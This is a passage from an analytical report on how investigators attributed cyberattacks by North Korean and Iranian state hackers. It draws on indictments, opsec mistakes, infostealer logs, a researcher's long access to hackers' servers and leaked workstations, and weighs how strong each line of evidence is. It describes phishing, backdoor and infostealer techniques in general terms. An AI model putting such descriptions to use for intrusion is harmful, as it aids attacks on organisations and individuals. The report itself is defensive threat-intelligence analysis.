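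The link between the accounts and Park is the weakest part of the attribution, because several people shared the accounts. In the spring of 2015, a man who presented himself as a North Korean diplomat used watsonhenny to discuss commodity shipments. Shields therefore argues that Park was either Kim Hyon Woo or one of the people with access to Kim's accounts. This supports the conspiracy charge but does not show that Park typed any particular command inside Sony or the bank. A complaint also needs only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

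Private researchers did part of this work. Security companies had already connected much of the malware, and anyone could see that the first follower of a Twitter account spreading the Sony malware was an account called @hyon_u. But the archive, the CV and the device records were in private accounts, and without warrants investigators would have identified only an alias. Shields also writes that the hackers often kept their real and operational accounts apart. Investigators searched about 1,000 accounts to find the exceptions.

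In September 2014, two months before the attack, the persona watsonhenny appears to have signed up for a file-sharing service that Sony used. No one recognised the name at the time. Rapid7, which sells software for testing a network's defences, cut off another persona, tty198410, because the connections came from addresses that North Korea uses. The user later got through from a different address.

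### Wool3n.H4t and his two names

Researchers without warrants identified a developer for Rocket Kitten, an Iranian espionage group that became active in 2014, but they disagreed about who he was. Trend Micro's *Rocket Kitten Showing Its Claws* describes the first attempt. The metadata of most of the group's documents listed the nickname Wool3n.H4t as the last person to edit them. The nickname also appeared in a debug string in the group's keylogger, a program that records what a victim types. The analysts then found a hacking blog under the same nickname. Its only two entries were signed "Masoud_pk", which Trend Micro suggested might be his real identity.

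In November 2015 the security company Check Point gave a different name, tracing Wool3n.H4t to Yaser Balaghi, a programmer in Tehran. Check Point's *Rocket Kitten* reports that the group had failed to protect its phishing server, so the researchers could read its database of victims, which listed 1,600 targets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Opsec Blunders Expose Rocket Kitten Masterminds*, Balaghi was active on programming forums and had advertised for work on a personal website. The site had been offline since August 2014, but the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had a copy. Check Point also found a CV whose projects included a "Phishing Attacks System" for "a cyber-organization".

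The CV is striking evidence that Balaghi built phishing tools for somebody, but it does not establish by itself that he built Rocket Kitten's. That also depends on tying him to the nickname Wool3n.H4t. The metadata and the debug string were good evidence that one developer used that nickname, but linking a nickname to a person is riskier, because two people can choose the same one and a blog can have a false signature. If Check Point is right, Trend Micro guessed the wrong man, though it had presented the guess as a possibility.

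In September 2024 American prosecutors charged three men with hacking for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, including the theft of documents from Donald Trump's election campaign. The Department of Justice's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* lists one of them as Yaser Balaghi, aged 37, who would have been about 28 when Check Point published. He may be the man Check Point identified, but the announcement does not mention Rocket Kitten, and a matching name and a plausible age are not enough to show that he is.

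### A ransom note with an author

In June 2022 the security company Secureworks investigated a ransomware attack by an Iranian group it calls COBALT MIRAGE. Secureworks' *Opsec Mistakes Reveal COBALT MIRAGE Threat Actors* describes how the intruders got in through flaws that had been public since August 2021. They enabled a built-in Windows account with the group's usual password, P@ssw0rd1234, and encrypted several servers, then deleted tools and logs to hide their activity.

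The group normally left its ransom demand as plain text, but this time it had also made a PDF, and the intruders missed a copy in the folder they had worked from. The PDF's metadata listed the author as "ahmad khatibi" and the creation date as 17 December 2021, in a time zone matching Iran's. A LinkedIn profile listed an Ahmad Khatibi as chief executive of Afkar System, an Iranian company.

A hacker could have planted the name to incriminate somebody else, so Secureworks looked for other evidence. That same month, an anonymous account called Lab Dookhtegan had accused Khatibi and his company of working for the Guard's intelligence organisation. The account had leaked genuine Iranian hacking tools since 2019. Secureworks thought the accusation made it less likely that the name was planted. The accusation is useful support, though nobody knows where Lab Dookhtegan gets its information.

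A separate chain of evidence, which is easier to check, led to another man, Mansour Ahmadi. Registration and website records connected two of the group's domains to a server hosting the websites of two Iranian companies, Najee Technology and Secnerd. A related domain hosted a code-sharing site with a user called unkn19wn. The Gmail address used to register Najee's website contained the same nickname, and the registration record gave Ahmadi's name. Iranian company records list him as Najee's chief executive. His name was also on the registration of another domain, which had pointed to one of COBALT MIRAGE's servers.

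Secureworks did this without a warrant, using files that a victim shared and patient searches of public records. But it could not confirm that the companies worked for the Guard, or determine whether the state had ordered the ransomware attacks or the contractors had carried them out for their own profit. Investigators with access to private messages or payment records might be able to find out.

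The tools and the password were more useful as warnings than the ransom note, which appeared on the victim's network only at the end of the attack. Secureworks had publicly described the group's methods in May 2022, and the group was still using many of them in June, so a defender who had read the description could have looked for them. This victim still lost its servers. Publishing a group's habits helps only if potential victims act on the information, and patching the old flaws would have helped more.

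### What happened after the naming

In September 2022 prosecutors charged Ahmadi, Khatibi and a third man with attacks on hundreds of victims, including power companies and a domestic violence shelter. OPB's *U.S. charges 3 Iranian nationals in global hacking campaign* (2022) quotes Philip Sellinger, the U.S. Attorney for New Jersey, as saying the men could no longer "operate anonymously from the shadows". American officials had likewise presented the charges against Park as part of a strategy to deter attacks by naming and shaming the people responsible, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges North Korean Hacker for WannaCry and Sony Cyber Attacks* (2018).

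Hackers who are named do risk arrest if they travel to a country that would extradite them, and sanctions make it harder for them to work for foreign clients, as Park did in Dalian. The US Treasury sanctioned Park and Chosun Expo in 2018. It sanctioned ten people and two organisations alongside the 2022 charges, according to Arab News' *3 Iranian citizens charged in broad hacking campaign in US* (2022).

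The charges did not lead to immediate arrests. TechTarget's *Lazarus Group hacker charged in Wannacry Sony attacks* found no indication that the Justice Department knew where Park was; he had apparently returned to North Korea in 2014. TRT World's *US charges three Iranians over ransomware attacks* (2022) reports that the three Iranians were thought to be in Iran. The three men charged in 2024 were still free when prosecutors announced their case, according to The Hacker News' *Election Interference and Cybercrimes* (2024). Hackers often work from countries that refuse to extradite them, as JURIST's *US DOJ charges three men in Iran cyber-plot to undermine US election* (2024) notes. None of the charges described here has been tested at trial.

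Public naming came months or years after the attacks:

| Case | Attack or start of activity | Public naming | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | September 2018 | 3 years 10 months |
| Bangladesh Bank | February 2016 | September 2018 | 2 years 7 months |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | September 2018 | 1 year 4 months |
| Rocket Kitten | about July 2014 | November 2015 | 1 year 4 months |
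| COBALT MIRAGE | October 2020 | September 2022 | 1 year 11 months |
| Trump campaign | May 2024 | September 2024 | 4 months |

The time shown in the table for COBALT MIRAGE starts from the earliest conduct in the charges, but only about three months passed between the attack with the PDF and the charges.

Naming individual hackers does not seem to have deterred their groups, whose hacking mostly did not fall off afterwards. The clearest case is North Korea's Lab 110, which employed Park. It is probably the unit that the eleven governments call the 110 Research Institute, and one of that institute's groups carried out the Bybit theft in 2025. Park himself may have stopped hacking, or may never have been important.

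Reports had exposed Rocket Kitten before Check Point named anyone. Check Point found that the group made minimal changes to its tools and phishing domains after those reports, and it was still attacking people in October 2015. Check Point told Infosecurity Magazine that law enforcement was acting on its findings. *Flying Kitten to Rocket Kitten*, by the research project Iran Threats, concludes that publications about Rocket Kitten changed the group's behaviour but did not end its campaigns.

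The same study has the best example of exposure stopping a group. Flying Kitten, an earlier Iranian group, ended its campaigns after researchers wrote about it. But less than three months later, Rocket Kitten began attacking the Iranian activists Flying Kitten had targeted. The study also found shared code between the two groups, so Iran may have lost some infrastructure and a few months but kept the team.

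Sanctions on Iranian contractors have a similar record. In 2019 the Treasury sanctioned people linked to Net Peygard Samavat. The company, later known as Emennet Pasargad, was central to Iran's interference in the 2020 American election, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. government charges three Iranians in Trump campaign hack*. In September 2020 the Department of Justice (2020) presented a week of indictments and sanctions as an effort to "disrupt and deter" Iranian hackers. The hacking that prosecutors charged in the COBALT MIRAGE case began the next month.

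Later activity by the Guard is weaker evidence about deterrence, because different people may have been responsible. Recorded Future's *GreenCharlie Infrastructure Linked to US Political Campaign Targeting* (2024) describes a group that very probably works for the Guard's intelligence organisation and was active in August 2024. Its activity shows that the 2022 charges did not deter the Guard, but it is a separate cluster from COBALT MIRAGE, so we can't tell from it whether the charges deterred Ahmadi and Khatibi. There might have been more attacks if nobody had been charged. Nobody can observe that, but a large deterrent effect should be easier to see than this.

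The Trump campaign case is the fastest of the six. The hackers again made mistakes that helped investigators, such as reusing infrastructure from earlier attacks and using some accounts that dated from 2018. The Record's *US charges three Iranians allegedly behind Trump campaign hack* reports that the indictment lists internet addresses one of the men used and includes a photograph of the front door of a building where he may have worked.

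There was also a warning sign on 23 May 2024, when the hackers failed to log in to a campaign adviser's email account and the provider issued a password recovery code. They got in anyway and used that account to reach a campaign official's. From late June they offered the stolen documents to people connected with Joe Biden's campaign, and later to journalists, under the name Robert. "Robert" remained active after the operation became public, CyberScoop reports, and an FBI official said the bureau could not be fully confident that the hackers were out of the victims' accounts. On 26 September a reporter published one of the stolen files, about the vice-presidential candidate JD Vance. The Justice Department unsealed the charges the next day.

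## Operators infected by password-stealing malware

The FBI needed warrants to learn which accounts shared a device with the personas behind the Sony attack. Private researchers can sometimes find similar links between accounts without a warrant if an operator's computer is infected with an infostealer, malware that steals saved passwords.

### What one infection reveals

An infostealer usually comes disguised as something the user wants, such as a free copy of paid software. When the user runs it, it copies the browser's saved passwords, cookies, history and autofill data, and often takes a screenshot and copies some files. It sends all of this to a criminal's server, often within minutes, along with a description of the machine. This bundle is called an infostealer log.

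Criminals who spread infostealers infect so many people that they rarely look closely at any one victim. They sell the logs of stolen data in bulk on criminal markets and Telegram channels, where older logs often circulate for free. Security companies also collect these logs, mainly to warn clients about leaked passwords. If a company searches its collection for an email address from a North Korean campaign, it may find that an infected machine belonged to an operator.

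An infostealer log reveals a lot because people do many things on one computer. An operator might run five personas with separate email addresses and no public connection between them, but if they use all five in one browser, a single log lists them together. A VPN doesn't prevent this, because the infostealer takes data stored on the computer and doesn't need to intercept its internet traffic. Operators who test their own malware on a computer they also use for work, as BitMEX's Victor did, take a similar risk because the malware copies their files too.

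Translated text adds a lot of information in the North Korean cases. The web version of Google Translate puts the text in the page's address, so the browsing history records whatever the user translated. An infostealer's log can therefore contain private messages even if the malware never opened the chat program.

### The machine linked to the Bybit theft

Hudson Rock, which sells warnings based on infostealer logs, found a North Korean malware developer's saved logins in a log from LummaC2, an infostealer that criminals rent. Hudson Rock's *Exclusive Look Inside a Compromised North Korean APT Machine* reports that the logins included a Gmail address, trevorgreer9312. Silent Push had already found that someone had used this address to register the domain bybit-assessment a few hours before the theft from Bybit.

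The rest of the log fits a malware developer. The machine had professional programming software and Enigma Protector, a commercial tool that can hide a program's contents from antivirus software. The user had bought two domains and created addresses on them that began with "zoom", apparently to pass malware off as the video-calling program. A Dropbox account had folders named after IP addresses, which Hudson Rock thinks held stolen files. The user connected through Astrill and appeared to be in the United States, but the browser was set to simplified Chinese and the user had translated text into Korean.

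This is good evidence that the user made malware and could use the email account, and fairly good evidence that the user was North Korean. The evidence linking the user to the theft is much weaker. Several people may have shared the account, as the hackers in the Park case did. The domain's name suits a fake job assessment, but the thieves reached Bybit through Safe and were already inside Safe's systems when someone registered the domain. Hudson Rock itself thinks the user probably belonged to a separate subgroup. *INSIDE THE MACHINE*, by the pseudonymous blogger cyberwarrior76, mentions reports that a Contagious Interview team was targeting Bybit at about the same time as the thieves. If those reports are right, the machine may have belonged to that team rather than to the thieves.

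Outsiders can't easily check the log. Hudson Rock invites readers to find the email address in its online simulation of the machine, but the simulation shows only what the company put in it. Hudson Rock also doesn't say when the machine was infected, so it is unclear whether anyone could have found the log before the theft.

### The programmer behind Polyfill.io

A second machine revealed much more. On 6 August 2024 its user downloaded a fake software installer from a file-sharing site, and the LummaC2 malware stole more than 100 sets of login details and more than 7,000 browsing records. Hudson Rock's *How One Infostealer Infection Solved a Global Supply Chain Mystery* uses this data to link North Korea to the attack on Polyfill.io.

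Polyfill.io supplied code that helps older browsers display modern websites. Many sites loaded this code from Polyfill.io on every visit, so whoever controlled Polyfill.io could change what those sites did. Funnull, a Chinese company that delivers web content for other businesses, acquired Polyfill.io in early 2024. By June the code was sending mobile users to gambling and scam sites. The attack affected more than 100,000 websites.

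The infected machine had a saved password for the Cloudflare account that managed Polyfill, and a developer's login for the system Funnull used to manage domain names. A researcher at the security company Infoblox confirmed that the login page's domain shared infrastructure with Funnull. The browsing history contained translated work messages. On 10 June 2024 somebody complained that Polyfill's script was not showing, and on 28 June the team discussed moving to a new domain. In another message, somebody told the user to put the code that altered web pages in a separate file, so that outsiders who received the rest of the program would not see it. The passwords, browsing records and messages all agree and would be hard to fake together, so the log is strong evidence that the user worked on Polyfill for Funnull.

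It is less certain that the user was North Korean. The user translated English and Chinese messages into Korean and replies out of Korean, but many South Koreans or ethnic Koreans in China might do the same. Hudson Rock also cites a password that began with "nk", which is very thin evidence. The false identities are better evidence, because the user held remote jobs under several names and used someone else's Social Security number for one of them, which closely fits the North Korean IT worker scheme. Hudson Rock had earlier traced another infected machine to a North Korean IT worker who wrote code for Funnull. The user was most likely a North Korean worker, but Hudson Rock's phrase "irrefutable proof" is too strong.

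Hudson Rock also says the user belonged to Contagious Interview, because the log contained logins for Stark Industries, a hosting company that group had used. Using the same hosting company does not prove membership, and the user behaved much more like a fake employee than a fake recruiter.

The evidence is weakest on whether the North Korean state was behind the Polyfill attack. The messages show Funnull's managers giving the user instructions, then cutting the user's pay to $3,000 a month for needing too much guidance. The user looks more like a programmer hired by a Chinese company than the mastermind Hudson Rock describes. North Korea may have taken a share of the salary without ordering the attack or even knowing about it.

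The same person had at least two other jobs. As "Ariel Cruz", the worker helped the American cryptocurrency exchange Gate.us set up its identity checks, which are meant to keep out sanctioned people, among others. A screenshot in the log shows the worker on a video call with Sumsub, which supplied the checks. When the exchange's staff had the worker test the system, the worker looked up real fugitives to use as test customers, and the system approved Saddam Hussein.

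Under the name "Wenyi Han", the worker was a developer at LR Techs, a Japanese consultancy. The browser had saved a file name that the worker used when copying a Google document. The name described the infrastructure of a closed-network data system at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science. Hudson Rock calls this espionage, and it may have been. However, the file name does not reveal what was in the document, and a developer might copy a client's technical notes for ordinary reasons. If the consultancy had noticed the copying, it would also have had difficulty telling espionage from ordinary work. An AI company would have the same difficulty if an employee who was allowed to handle model weights copied them.

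Neither employer seems to have caught the worker by the time of the infection. The worker had opened the consultancy's project board on 1 August and the exchange's identity-check dashboard on 6 August. A company that searched new infostealer logs for its own logins might have found this log and seen its employee's account next to several other people's names. That would have given the company a chance to catch a fake employee early, but only because the worker had downloaded malware.

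The worker used one set of passwords for public profiles, another for servers, and a separate one for the Polyfill account. This would have limited the damage if one website had leaked its customers' passwords, but it gave no protection against an infostealer that copied them all from the same machine.

### An internal payment site

In April 2026 an infected computer exposed the records of a network of North Korean IT workers. An anonymous source gave the data to ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces cryptocurrency payments. Bitcoinist (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, reproduces several of his posts about it.

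The computer belonged to a worker called Jerry. Its chat logs contained references to luckyguys, a website where workers reported their earnings to superiors and arranged to hand over the money. ZachXBT's data covers more than 390 accounts on the site, with messages and payment records. The site's default password was 123456, and ten accounts still had it when the source copied the data. ZachXBT's posts don't support cyberwarrior76's claim that this password secured the whole platform.

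The site's wallets had received more than $3.5 million since late November 2025. An administrator using the account PC-1234 confirmed each payment and gave out logins for cryptocurrency exchanges and payment apps. The account list included Korean names, job roles and locations, and the records mentioned three companies already under US sanctions. ZachXBT also followed the payments on public blockchains and found links to other groups of North Korean IT workers.

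These blockchain links are probably the best support for the attribution, because other investigators can check them without trusting the anonymous source. Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, froze one of the wallets in December 2025, four months before ZachXBT published. The site also went offline the day after his first posts, which suggests that it was real and that its managers were following news about it.

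Jerry and another worker had discussed stealing from Arcano, a blockchain game, but it isn't known whether they tried. The administrator had sent the group 43 training items on IDA Pro, a program for taking software apart to see how it works, so at least some of the workers were learning skills useful for hacking. ZachXBT still considered this network fairly unsophisticated compared with TraderTraitor, the group behind the Bybit theft.

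The workers knew that people were looking for them. In a Slack chat, one shared a blog post about a North Korean job applicant who had used a deepfake, and another asked whether it was about them. A colleague reminded them that they were not allowed to post outside links.

### Vangelis Stykas's 22 months on the hackers' servers

Vangelis Stykas, a Greek researcher and chief technology officer of the security company Kumio, carried out the longest known intrusion into North Korean hackers' systems. He presented it at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 6 August 2026, and the magazine Wired reported it the same day. He had been inside servers used by Contagious Interview since about October 2024 and had obtained about 5 terabytes of data.

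The infections may have opened the servers to Stykas or only added to what he could see. The Korean newspaper report *미국 보안업체에 뚫린 북한 해킹조직…1천640개 기업 공격 사실 확인* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026) says that he did not explain how he entered the servers, but did explain that infections on some operators' computers let him reach their work machines and their Slack and Discord chats. *Два года в тылу врага* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account, likewise describes access to several command servers, with infected workstations as an addition in some cases. cyberwarrior76 gives the common but less careful version, that he got in because the operators had infected themselves.

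It is also unclear whose malware infected the operators. They may have downloaded a stranger's infostealer, as the Funnull programmer did, or run their own tools on the wrong machine. cyberwarrior76 argues for the second explanation and concludes that the operators did not separate their test machines from their working ones, a separation any competent team sets up first. That seems plausible, but Stykas has not published the details needed to check it.

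#### How many victims

News reports gave several numbers, which measure different things. The figures for computers, working logins and warnings come from cyberwarrior76, whose account is second-hand.

| Figure | What it counts | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| About 96,000 | Developers' computers that ran a malicious software package | How many gave the operators anything useful |
| 1,640 | Companies in 57 countries that Stykas inferred were affected, from data on the operators' servers | What counted as "affected", and how many the operators entered |
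| 700 to 800 | Companies he judged severely exposed, for example through full control of a server or stolen cryptocurrency keys | How often the operators used this access |
| 175 or more | Organisations where he verified that stolen login details still worked | Whether the operators had logged in with them |
| 99 | Organisations he warned | How many had already noticed |

The published evidence does not support treating the 1,640 companies as breached, as Privacy Guides' *North Korean Hackers Breached Over 1,600 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) and many other reports do. A contractor's infected laptop might contain a company's password even if no one ever used it. The smallest victim count, 175, is the best supported, because working login details are a definite risk whatever the operators did with them. It probably undercounts those affected, since many passwords would have expired or changed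 before Stykas checked them.

*North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that WaterPlum, another name for the Contagious Interview group, had compromised 30,000 devices and taken funds or credentials from 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. The device count doesn't show how many companies were exposed, because a company can own many devices and a single contractor's device can expose many companies. Stykas found one contractor with keys to 30 organisations.

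Stykas named some of the victims, choosing ones he thought had responded well, including Boston Children's Hospital, Coinbase, the phone maker Oppo and part of the Flemish government. According to 헤럴드경제 미주판, the organisations changed passwords, ended contracts or took other steps, but some denied being victims or said there was no evidence of a North Korean link. Their responses suggest that at least some of his data was genuine, but don't confirm the figure of 1,640.

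According to cyberwarrior76, Stykas had released no slides, paper or list of technical clues when he spoke, and he kept his method secret. Secrecy may protect victims, and perhaps other researchers' access, but it prevents others from repeating the work or judging whether the servers he saw were typical. It is unlikely that the operators found him and controlled what he saw, because they would have had to let him warn their victims.

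#### What the operators took and left

According to Antipov, the operators almost always went for cryptocurrency and ignored everything else. At Boston Children's Hospital, they could have reached a database of Americans' health information from the pandemic. cyberwarrior76 infers that managers judge the teams on the cryptocurrency they bring in, so other data doesn't interest them.

On this evidence, a Contagious Interview team that got into an AI company might look for wallets and never touch the weights. But Hutchins of Expel warned that the teams keep their access to companies and that a North Korean espionage team could take it over. No such handover appears in the Stykas data. If one happened, the espionage team would not have to break in, so the company would have one less chance to detect it.

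#### Who noticed whom

The operators apparently failed to notice Stykas for 22 months. If he copied the 5 terabytes at an even pace, he took about 7.5 gigabytes a day. By March 2026 at the latest, companies he had warned were changing their passwords, so the operators were losing access to victims. They reportedly still did not look for an intruder, and may have attributed the losses to ordinary password changes.

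They do watch for some kinds of exposure. On 11 March 2025, about five months after Stykas got in, the internet-scanning company Validin published a blog post about Lazarus servers. *Contagious Interview*, a study by Validin and SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, found that the group's operators registered for free Validin accounts within about 24 hours. Looking up their own servers there would not have revealed an intruder who published nothing, and operators who closely follow public reports about themselves may still neglect their own logs.

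The case is therefore strong evidence of carelessness, and it also supports the idea that a patient intruder can stay unnoticed for a long time. Stykas went unnoticed by professional hackers, but they seem to have had little security of their own, and a leading AI company should be more likely to detect an intruder.

Many of the victims had missed the operators too. When Stykas checked, more than 175 organisations had not cancelled login details stored on a hacker's server, and most of them presumably did not know about the theft. These figures aren't enough to calculate a detection rate, because nobody has published how many of the 1,640 companies had an intruder in their network, how many found the problem themselves, or how quickly.

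Some of the operators' shortcuts were visible to their victims. InvisibleFerret, one of the group's malware programs, labels its web traffic "python-requests/2.25.1", the default label of a common programming tool. cyberwarrior76 says this makes the traffic trivial to identify, though it would stand out much less on a software developer's computer than on an accountant's. A security team would also have to be monitoring the infected computer, and Coinbase and Boston Children's Hospital both traced their exposure to a contractor's or personal device outside their own networks.

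## Leaked workstations, internal files and tools

Some of the largest exposures of state hackers came from people who knew whom they were exposing, whereas infostealers expose them by chance. In August 2025, two hackers published the contents of a workstation they attributed to North Korea's Kimsuky. That autumn, an anonymous group called KittenBusters began publishing internal files from Iran's Charming Kitten. Both releases show operators' daily work in much more detail than a server address can, but they are harder to interpret as evidence of carelessness because they also depended on somebody else's skill or access.

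### Mistakes, breaches and insider leaks

An operator who leaves a directory open has made a mistake that any stranger could exploit, so the exposed directory is direct evidence of the operator's habits. A hostile breach is weaker evidence because skilled hackers can get into well-run networks. To judge the target's discipline, we would need to know how the intruders got in, and they often keep that secret.

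An insider leak is even weaker evidence of a lapse by the operators, because someone with permission to read the files can copy them however well the operators hide from outsiders. The leak may show that the organisation gave too many people access or had an unhappy employee.

However the files got out, they can reveal bad habits, such as keeping passwords in a spreadsheet. An organisation is also careless if it knows its passwords are public and doesn't change them.

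### The workstation in *APT Down*

In *APT Down* (2025), Saber and cyb0rg describe 8.9 gigabytes of data they took in about June 2025 from two machines belonging to an operator they call KIM. The hacking magazine Phrack released the article on 8 August at the DEF CON conference. Saber said the discovery happened "by accident", according to The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government, But Was It Really North Korea?* (2025), but the article does not explain how the two got in.

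One machine was KIM's workstation, a Linux virtual machine running on a Windows PC. KIM had given it access to the PC's main drive, so the data includes files from both systems. These files include about 20,000 browsing history entries, a Word document full of passwords, and the source code and manuals for several backdoors. The other machine was a rented server that KIM used for phishing.

KIM took some precautions. The phishing site blocked visitors from security companies, and after stealing a password it sent the victim to an error page on the real website so that the failed login looked normal. A backdoor for Linux servers monitored ordinary incoming connections, without opening a port of its own, and responded only to those containing a secret combination of numbers.

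KIM was sloppy in other ways. The control page of the phishing site had a password, but it also let in anyone who sent a fixed cookie. Public records for one phishing domain showed an email address that KIM had used to register it. One server password was a simple pattern of neighbouring keyboard keys. The logins for the rented server and for KIM's domain registrar still worked on the morning of publication, about two months after the theft. Nobody had warned KIM, so the working logins suggest that KIM, like the operators Stykas watched, had not noticed the intruders.

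The data concerns many South Korean organisations, but it does not show that KIM broke into all of them:

| Organisation | Material on KIM's machines | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Ministry | Tools and logs for Onnara, the government's internal work system | Access to Onnara, which the government later confirmed |
| Foreign Ministry | Source code of its email platform | Theft of the code, but not necessarily of any email |
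| Ministry of Unification | Officials' login certificates and a list of passwords tried against the ministry's domain | Theft of certificates; it is unclear whether any password worked |
| Defense Counterintelligence Command and Supreme Prosecutors' Office | Staff addresses in phishing logs | Phishing attacks on their staff |
| LG Uplus, a mobile operator | Passwords for internal servers | A break-in, apparently through a supplier of password software |
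| KT, a telecoms company | Certificate and private key for its remote-support service | Theft of the key, and possibly access to customers |
| Naver and Kakao, internet companies | Fake login pages | Attacks on their users |

The Tribune's *South Korea tightens security measures after detecting signs of hacking* cites a Yonhap news agency list of organisations with signs of hacking, which includes Naver and Kakao. Fake login pages are much weaker evidence of a break-in than passwords for a company's internal servers.

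### What the victims knew

Phrack's staff tried to warn the victims. They contacted the Defense Counterintelligence Command on 16 June, and the Ministry of Unification, LG Uplus and South Korea's internet security agency on 17 July. They say the only replies came from anonymous people, and that communication then ended abruptly.

The Interior Ministry first commented on the case on 17 October, at a briefing described in Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety*. The ministry had learned through the National Intelligence Service in mid-July that someone had used the government's remote-work system to reach Onnara from an outside computer. It stopped the reuse of Onnara logins on 28 July and added a phone check to the remote-work system on 4 August. On 13 August, five days after the release at DEF CON, it cancelled the last valid stolen certificates.

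The intelligence service may have learned of the intrusion from Phrack's warnings, since the dates fit, but the ministry did not say so. The Ministry of Unification told The Diplomat that it had known about security vulnerabilities "in advance" through other agencies. It may have meant only that it knew before the public did.

The victims noticed very late. The intruders had access to Onnara from September 2022 to July 2025, according to Korea Herald's *E-government holes* (2025), an editorial on the official findings. They logged in through the government's own VPN with stolen certificates, the digital files that officials use to prove who they are. Their many failed login attempts also left records, but no alert went off, and apparently nobody checked the records in almost three years.

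The government counted about 650 stolen certificates and 12 stolen passwords, while Saber and cyb0rg mention thousands of certificate files. Both figures could be right, because one certificate can come with several files. Most of the certificates had expired by the time the ministry checked them, though they may have been valid when the intruders used them. Officials said the damage would not be great, but the Korea Herald points out that they did not know what the intruders had read.

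### Whether KIM was North Korean

Saber and cyb0rg attribute the machines to Kimsuky, but they think KIM is probably a Chinese citizen who works for both China and North Korea. Other researchers who have since examined the same data disagree about who KIM worked for.

KIM's working hours are weak evidence. Saber and cyb0rg found that KIM usually connected at about 9:00 and left by 17:00 Pyongyang time, and that the browser was set to Korean time. But that is about 8:00 to 16:00 in Beijing, which is also a plausible working day. KIM also took time off for the Dragon Boat Festival, a Chinese holiday that ran from 31 May to 2 June 2025, but the first two days were a weekend, when KIM might have been off anyway. Intel 471's *The Phrack leak* (2025) adds that North Korean hackers often work extremely long hours to meet quotas, which does not seem to match KIM's schedule.

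The language evidence is much stronger. S2W's *Detailed Analysis of Phrack's APT Down* (2025) reports that KIM used Google Translate to translate Korean into simplified Chinese, but read Chinese search results and security blogs and used Chinese video sites without translation. KIM also used Baidu Cloud, a Chinese service that asks users for identity documents, though an operator could borrow an account. Intel 471 argues that KIM was probably not faking the evidence, because it comes from KIM's own machines and not from an attack on someone else, where hackers sometimes plant foreign words in malware to mislead investigators.

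DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) makes the main case that KIM was North Korean. It concludes with high confidence that KIM was a native North Korean operator working in China or with Chinese support, and describes KIM as fluent in Korean. As evidence, it cites Korean documents, Korean labels in system logs, and KIM's use of software that turns scanned Korean pages into text.

This evidence is less convincing than it looks. Most of the Korean documents in DomainTools' own inventory are South Korean specifications and product catalogues, which KIM was presumably studying to attack the systems they describe. The notes on building and using the Linux backdoor are in Chinese. The Korean labels may have come from the victims' software. Someone who could not read Korean would also have a good reason to convert a scanned page into text, so they could put it through a translation program.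 An appendix to the same analysis reports that researchers thought KIM was probably a Chinese hacker who imitated Kimsuky or worked with it.

KIM's tools also suggest a link to China. One was an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break in, for a VPN product made by the American company Ivanti. Mandiant attributes attacks using this flaw to UNC5221, a suspected Chinese espionage group, and Saber and cyb0rg found that KIM's copy used some of the same commands as those attacks. Its instructions included the line "contact us if the exploit fails". One file name contains the date 20 December 2024, before Ivanti disclosed the flaw in January 2025. If the date is right, KIM had the exploit when few people outside UNC5221 knew about the flaw. Chinese developers might have shared it with a North Korean, but it seems more likely that KIM was a Chinese customer.

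Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX, who has tracked North Korean hackers for years, told The Diplomat that neither the malware nor the infrastructure matched Kimsuky's. He thought KIM was a lower-tier operator aligned with China. S2W also concluded that KIM was unlikely to be directly connected to Kimsuky, noting that KIM had built phishing sites with evilgophish, a free toolkit that no one had seen Kimsuky use.

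The best evidence linking KIM to Kimsuky is the domains. KIM's files contained settings for nid-security, a domain tied to a phishing campaign that the South Korean security company AhnLab had attributed to Kimsuky in November 2023. But DomainTools dates an anonymous registration of the domain to 2024, after AhnLab had published its findings, so someone new may have bought it after its previous owner let it lapse. Saber and cyb0rg themselves raise the possibility that KIM deliberately pointed domains at addresses linked to Kimsuky. S2W found some overlap with Kimsuky's infrastructure, but the timing and structure did not fit.

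The targets fit both countries. North Korea and China would both like to know what South Korea's Ministry of Unification is planning. KIM also looked at government and military websites in Taiwan, which matters much more to China than to North Korea.

AhnLab's *Larva-25010* collects seven notes the company wrote in August and September 2025 and adds further analysis. It takes a middle position on KIM, whom the company calls Larva-25010. AhnLab concludes that KIM spoke Chinese and no Korean, and belonged to an organisation that worked from 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, except public holidays. It also found that KIM had scanned for vulnerable systems in Taiwan and Japan. Yet AhnLab states that KIM had worked with Kimsuky, which is difficult to assess because its published summary doesn't explain how.

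The evidence makes it very likely that KIM was Chinese, but it is less clear who gave the orders. Intel 471 considers it slightly more likely that KIM served Chinese interests than North Korean ones, which may be too cautious given the tools and the interest in Taiwan. North Korea could have hired a Chinese contractor, but Barnhart doubts that Kimsuky needed one. In October 2025 the South Korean government still had not established who was responsible. *APT Down* is therefore a poor example of North Korean carelessness, even though its title calls the data "The North Korea Files".

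### The files from Department 40

KittenBusters published the files in "episodes" on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They come from Department 40, the Revolutionary Guard unit behind Charming Kitten. The department has a team of hackers and two other sections, called the Brothers and the Sisters, according to Iran International. Its head, Abbas Rahrovi, runs two of the three front companies that formally employ the staff, with help from his wife, who leads the Sisters. The data the hackers steal goes into a database called Kashef ("Revealer"), which agents can search for a person's phone calls, flights and contacts.

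Much of the leak is office paperwork. Operators filed monthly reports on their hours and completed tasks, according to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Other forms recorded how many phishing messages they sent, how many passwords they captured and how long they kept access to each mailbox. Supervisors added comments such as "approved" or "escalate to analysis". A log of people entering and leaving the office matches the times of some attacks, so the operators probably worked together in one building.

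The reports also show what hindered the operators. The Indian security company CloudSEK (2025) describes Majid, who built fake shops and social media accounts. Microsoft kept suspending his accounts, Facebook restricted others after detecting a payment card under sanctions, and he had to buy four to six SIM cards for each platform. These companies interrupted his work, perhaps without knowing who he was.

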